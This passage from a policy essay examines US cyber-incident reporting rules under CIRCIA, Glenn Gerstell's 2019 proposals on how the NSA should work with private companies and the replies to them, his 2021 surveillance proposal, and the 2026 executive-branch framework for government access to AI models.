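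AI-assisted hacking has already exposed a limit in the proposed rule, which places the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an incident. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic had the best view of all 30 targets, but the rule probably would not have required it to report, because the attackers had misused its product rather than broken into its network. Anthropic published its account voluntarily, about two months after detecting the activity.

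### Why industry objected

Companies complained that the proposed rule covered too many organisations and too many incidents. CISA estimated that it would apply to 316,244 organisations. It would cover any organisation in the 16 sectors that was too large to count as a small business, as well as certain small businesses in particular fields. An incident could count even if it affected nothing critical, so a large food manufacturer might have to report a serious breach of its payroll system. Fein and colleagues report that several speakers at CISA's town-hall meetings in June 2026 warned that the agency would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. Jaikaran gives the case for a low threshold, which is that the government needs many reports to find the significant attacks and the patterns among them. This argument holds only if CISA has enough analysts to read the reports.

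Cost is a weaker objection, at least on the agency's figures. CISA put the total at $2.6 billion over eleven years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. That averages about $4,400 for each organisation covered, or $400 a year, though those that suffer an attack would pay much more. Jaikaran cites an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024. If losses stayed at that level, the rule would pay for itself by preventing about 0.05% of them, though nobody has yet shown that it would prevent that much.

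Duplication is the most persuasive complaint. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes a government count that 22 federal agencies already require incident reports and only three of them accept another agency's form. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But CISA's proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The rule's text is not public, so companies can't yet check how well it fits. Healey doubts that harmonisation can succeed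 until governments work out which decisions each report should inform, since those decisions determine what to ask and how soon.

Some companies also objected to the 72-hour deadline, because victims know little so early. CISA replied that they could send what they knew and add to it later. The companies' other objection was to having details of their defences and unfixed weaknesses collected in one place. That is harder to answer, because a government database of weaknesses in critical infrastructure would be an attractive target, and the SolarWinds attackers got into federal agencies.

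### Did it take a crisis?

The law's passage fits Gerstell's claim that governments act only after a crisis. According to Jaikaran, Congress began considering mandatory reporting as ransomware attacks and data breaches mounted in 2020 and 2021. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns raised by SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The law passed only ten months after the pipeline attack.

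The crisis did much less to speed up the rules that followed. Congress gave CISA two years to propose them and another 18 months to finish them, so most of the wait since 2022 was planned. CISA then missed its October 2025 deadline. It had already moved its target to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). A lapse in funding for its parent department, Homeland Security, then forced it to postpone the town halls planned for March and April, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains. It missed a third target, in September.

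The slow rulemaking that Kaal emphasises therefore explains more of the seven years than the fast technology that Gerstell emphasises. Some of that time was spent on consultation, which is reasonable for a rule that affects over 300,000 organisations. But other democracies have moved faster. Healey mentions reporting duties in the European Union and a rule in India that requires notice within six hours.

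### The lapse of the 2015 law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats, including with the government, but does not require them to report incidents or ransom payments. Its ten-year term ended on 1 October 2025. Congress and President Trump revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A post in the Open Legal Blog Archive describes sharing under the Act as still available in 2026, "but only through September". Its status since then is unclear.

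The Act lapsed for six weeks in 2025, covering most of the time between when Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign and when it described the campaign publicly. Companies could still exchange warnings during those weeks, but their lawyers had more reason to object without the Act's protection. Congress already had a suitable law and let it expire, so policy lag does not explain this failure.

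## Dividing the work with private companies, and how commentators answered

Gerstell expects companies to do much more than report hacks. His third implication is that businesses will have to take over some national security work because so much technology and data has moved into private hands. He gives three causes: attackers now target every kind of company as well as the military, companies hold most of the new data, and China's technological ambitions directly threaten American firms.

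Gerstell thought government had already lost its lead in many technologies that matter for security, with exceptions such as nuclear energy and cryptography. The most powerful computing and most sophisticated algorithms were probably coming from university laboratories and companies like Google and Amazon. The gap was wider in data. The larger antivirus firms, with sensors on their customers' networks, knew more at any moment about the state of the world's networks than any government agency. Private satellite companies had ended the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's monopoly on imagery.

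### What companies would owe the government

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the owners of physical infrastructure learned that the public expected them to help protect it. Gerstell expects society to make similar demands of companies that hold data, requiring them to keep it safe and accurate and to use it properly. He thinks companies will also have to do more to defend themselves, with "active support" from the security agencies, because government can't stop every attack and the law generally forbids victims to hack back. For now, companies want classified warnings from the agencies, which in turn want details of intrusions.

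He then goes much further, writing that companies should have a greater responsibility to collect, analyse and retain the new data, and to make it available to the government for national security purposes with "appropriate safeguards". He doesn't describe the safeguards, and he concedes that they would not settle every worry about privacy and liability. In the next paragraph he says he is not advocating any particular approach, "much less suggesting greater surveillance powers". The two passages are hard to reconcile, because a duty to keep data for the government's use would let the agencies see more even if Congress never changed the surveillance statutes.

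In return, Gerstell suggests, the agencies might keep only the work in which government has a recognised advantage or must act alone. He thinks this would avoid a bloated security sector and excessive surveillance. The idea makes sense for satellite photographs, since an agency that can buy ordinary images need only build satellites to take the ones no company sells. It is less reassuring for personal data, because an agency that collected very little itself could still see more than before if it could draw on everything companies had collected.

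### China, Britain and Europe

China's central government keeps a vast databank on its citizens, from facial recognition to DNA, and Gerstell calls this "antithetical to our values". But China is also one of his main reasons for bringing American companies closer to the government. Beijing uses both government and business to pursue its strategic goals, while American firms are largely free to pursue profit. Chinese investors could also sidestep the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which limits foreign stakes in sensitive industries, by backing start-ups or working in university laboratories.

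Gerstell thinks companies are better placed than governments to police such investments, and they may well know more about who is investing. But a start-up short of cash has little reason to look closely at its investors, because it gains from taking the money while the country bears most of the risk.

Gerstell looks to Europe for alternatives but suspects that American business and politics would not accept Britain's "integrated cybercenters" or the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps companies defend themselves, while the GDPR restricts what companies may do with personal data and gives intelligence agencies no new access to it. Neither is a precedent for companies storing data on the agencies' behalf.

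Gerstell floats, without endorsing, measures that include joint work on quantum computing and a requirement that companies share proprietary data and technology "directly relevant to national security". He also raises a national service obligation to supply the government with technical experts. Conscripted engineers might help with urgent repairs, but they would be a poor answer to the shortage that worries him most, because by his own account it takes many years to learn how rivals use a new technology.

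### Landau's case for a civilian agency

The fullest reply came thirteen days later from Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity and policy at Tufts University. In *The NSA General Counsel's Proposal for a Moonshot*, Landau (2019) accepts most of Gerstell's diagnosis, including that society has had too little time to adjust its norms to digital technology and that the agencies lack people who combine technical and intelligence skills. She also thinks that no company, however much it spends, can hold off a determined and capable state. But she rejects a larger role for the NSA in protecting companies.

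Americans have already had that argument, she says, and "the answer has been no". In 1965 the United States put a civilian body, the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of developing computer security for the parts of government outside national security, while most countries gave such work to a security agency. Congress reaffirmed that choice in the Computer Security Act of 1987, over the NSA's objections. The bureau, now called NIST, writes the encryption standards and security guidelines for the civilian side of government, and the Department of Homeland Security enforces the requirements. The NSA secures the national security side.

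Companies around the world use NIST's standards too. Landau attributes this to trust, because NIST does not regulate them and is not a spy agency. A company buying encryption can rarely tell whether the designers know of a hidden weakness, and a code-breaking agency has a motive to leave one. She argues that after Snowden's disclosures, NSA involvement in American products would probably hurt their sales abroad.

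Landau concedes that NIST has at times seemed too much under the influence of the NSA, which has far more cryptographic expertise. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after reports based on Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. The episode supports her view of the NSA, but it also shows that a civilian agency needs enough experts of its own to refuse bad advice.

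Landau says that NIST's budget is too small for the task her alternative would give it, and that Homeland Security and the FBI have not been up to the job. Even a well-funded NIST would mostly write standards, which make break-ins harder but do not give a hospital anyone to call when a foreign intelligence service is inside its network. She argues strongly against putting the NSA in charge but less convincingly that anyone else was ready.

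Landau takes Gerstell's call for collaboration to mean that the intelligence community should run civilian cybersecurity. He doesn't write that. He puts the greater burden on companies, poses the British model as a question and says that European-style cooperation might seem "inappropriate if not impossible" in America. But her inference has some basis, because he wants the security agencies to have a "vital role" in reshaping the balance and never mentions NIST or Homeland Security, which already did much of the civilian work he was discussing. Someone who read only the essay might think the choice was between companies and the intelligence agencies.

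### Who protects data that companies hold

Landau's other disagreement concerns the Fourth Amendment, under which investigators often need to show a judge probable cause and get a warrant before they search. But under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people generally lose this protection for information they have voluntarily given to someone else. Police normally need a warrant to search a bedroom for a list of medicines. If a pharmacy has the same list, the customer may have no constitutional objection to the police getting it there, although a statute may still protect it.

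In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they had physically intruded on the car. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed but wrote separately that the third-party doctrine is "ill suited to the digital age", because people now reveal which websites they visit, whom they email and what medicines they buy by going about their lives. Her opinion did not change the law, but Landau uses it to argue that the growth of company-held data is a reason for stronger protection against the government.

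Gerstell starts from the same facts. He asks what privacy means when companies such as Amazon and Google "already know so much about you", and concludes that the country must recalibrate the balance between government and business. Landau also wants a recalibration, but in nearly the opposite direction. The facts alone don't show which of them is right. But the FBI can arrest people and Amazon can't, so someone who lets Amazon know what they read has not obviously agreed to let the FBI know too.

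Neither of them discusses *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2018. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-location records from a phone company without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that they generally needed a warrant even though the company held the records. The ruling moved the law somewhat closer to Sotomayor's position. The majority was troubled that such records let the government reconstruct a person's past movements. The duty Gerstell describes, to retain data for the agencies, would create more of these records.

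*Carpenter* supports Landau's argument less than it first appears to. The Court left the third-party doctrine in place for ordinary business records such as bank statements. It also said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, the field Gerstell was writing about.

### What was the essay for?

Other commentators wondered why the NSA's top lawyer had published the essay. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity*, posted on 1 October 2019, found it extraordinary mainly because of its author's position. He wrote that the NSA does not normally "philosophize for 6000 unclassified words", and asked whether it was preparing for a policy, a law or a budget request. The essay was less unusual than this implies, since Gerstell had discussed some of the same ideas in his two speeches of 2018.

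Charlie Warzel read the essay as a plea to Congress for funds. In a passage that Schneier quotes, he points out that "resources" appears eight times and "investment" eleven. The counts are right, but four of the eleven uses of "investment" concern foreign investment in companies. Gerstell openly wants more money, but he does not think it would be enough, and he proposes a narrower role for the agencies, which would be odd in a simple budget request.

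AppleInsider's *The NSA remains uninterested in our safety by calling for encryption weakening* argues that Gerstell's essay implicitly calls for encryption backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let a government read protected messages. The editorial concedes that Gerstell never uses the term. Its main evidence is his remark that the agencies must find a way to work with companies "to obtain the data needed" for their missions.

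The evidence that Gerstell was calling for encryption backdoors is weak. He discusses encryption only in connection with quantum computers, and the data he describes is mostly data that companies can already read. A backdoor would also undermine the "more impervious defenses" he hopes for, because criminals and foreign spies could look for it too. He doesn't rule out a duty to decrypt data, and a broad duty to share it could in principle grow into one, but the same could be said of almost any proposal for sharing data.

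Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, praised the essay. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. On 11 September 2019 another commissioner, Katharina McFarland, sent the essay to the members, who included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Schmidt replied that he was impressed with Gerstell's "depth of argument" and that "a lot of this applies to us". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained the email through a records request.

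According to the timestamps, he replied two minutes after McFarland's message, so he had either already read the essay or was reacting to the closing paragraphs she had pasted in as a summary. His reply gives a friendly first impression, but it is not evidence that the essay influenced the commission's later report.

Schneier made a more useful point in the comments under his own post. He trusts well-run states more than well-run multinationals, but thinks things work best when governments, companies, the press and campaign groups all watch one another. This is a problem for Gerstell whatever his motives were, because if the security agencies come to depend on companies for data, and companies come to depend on the agencies for protection, each has less reason to expose the other's abuses.

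### The surveillance proposal of 2021

In 2021, after he had left the NSA, Gerstell called for new surveillance powers in response to the SolarWinds attack. The hackers had rented servers inside the United States from Amazon, and the NSA may not monitor domestic networks except the military's. In a Politico article quoted by The Washington Times (2021), Gerstell argued that foreign hackers were deliberately exploiting a system designed to protect Americans' civil liberties.

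Kim Zetter gave more detail in *Mind the Gap*. If the NSA sees a large amount of data going from an American computer to one in Europe and then to St Petersburg, it may suspect theft, but it cannot look inside the American computer. The FBI can apply for a warrant, but Gerstell said this takes several days, and by then the hackers may have moved on. In an emergency, the law lets the FBI monitor without a warrant for up to seven days. It must still have probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent, and Gerstell said investigators rarely know who has rented the machine.

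Gerstell proposed letting an agency inspect a suspect computer without a warrant. The monitoring might last no more than 72 hours and would cover only that machine's internet address. The agency could use the data only to find out whether foreign hackers were using the computer, and would have to delete it after a set time. An independent privacy board would watch for abuse. He suggested the FBI or Homeland Security as alternatives to the NSA.

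An unnamed expert on the surveillance court told Zetter that the proposal bypassed the probable cause requirement. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, asked what would happen if the suspect machine belonged to a presidential campaign. He preferred to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, which would push hackers onto servers abroad that the NSA can already break into. Zetter notes that hackers could evade verification by hijacking a verified customer's server.

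Senator Ron Wyden objected that the government had failed to notice the same hackers in nine federal agencies, where it had full authority to look. That is a good reason to doubt that the new power would have stopped SolarWinds, but a weaker reason to oppose using the power to trace an intrusion quickly once somebody has spotted it. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, told senators that he was not seeking new authorities for the agency.

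By the time of his 2021 proposal, Gerstell had left office and a major attack had exposed a particular gap, so it would be unfair to treat the proposal as proof that his 2019 disclaimer was insincere. The critics who suspected that his reasoning led towards more domestic surveillance were right, but they were less accurate about the form it would take. He asked for neither backdoors nor a general right to companies' data, and he was willing to leave the NSA out of it.

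### Access to AI models in 2026

AI provided the clearest test of Gerstell's forecast about government and business. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI models that could be used for hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Officials develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and, according to the order, not intended to create a licensing requirement.

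This moves work from NIST to the NSA. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The new order only requires officials to consult NIST. Landau's objection has some force here, although assessing how well a model can hack is closer to the NSA's expertise than writing standards for civilian software is.

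How voluntary the scheme is remains in dispute. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received approval for a broad release in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

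The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of the administration, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the argument doesn't depend on bad motives, because a company that has watched the government pull a rival's product has a strong reason to agree to the next request. Just Security had argued in June that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that lacked a statutory basis, but export controls gave the administration another way to stop a release.

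Gerstell was right that the relationship would change, though many outcomes would fit his phrase "greatly altered." As he expected, companies built the technology and the government had to ask to see it. The arrangement also resembles his idea of making companies share technology relevant to national security. He put less weight on the government's power to coerce companies, a power that became plain with the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The framework covers AI models, so it has little bearing on his more contentious suggestion that companies store personal data for the agencies to use.

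The agencies' influence kept growing through the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA wanted this access in August, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In October the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The portfolio includes domestic technology and economic policy, which are well outside the narrow role Gerstell had proposed for the intelligence agencies.

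He had also wanted those agencies to contribute to public debate about the new balance. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished on 13 October. NIST's earlier agreements did not make test results public either, but anyone can read and criticise its encryption standards, which outsiders can't do with a classified test or an unpublished framework. Conner lists basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. If it does, allies would have to rely on the NSA's account of what an American model can do.
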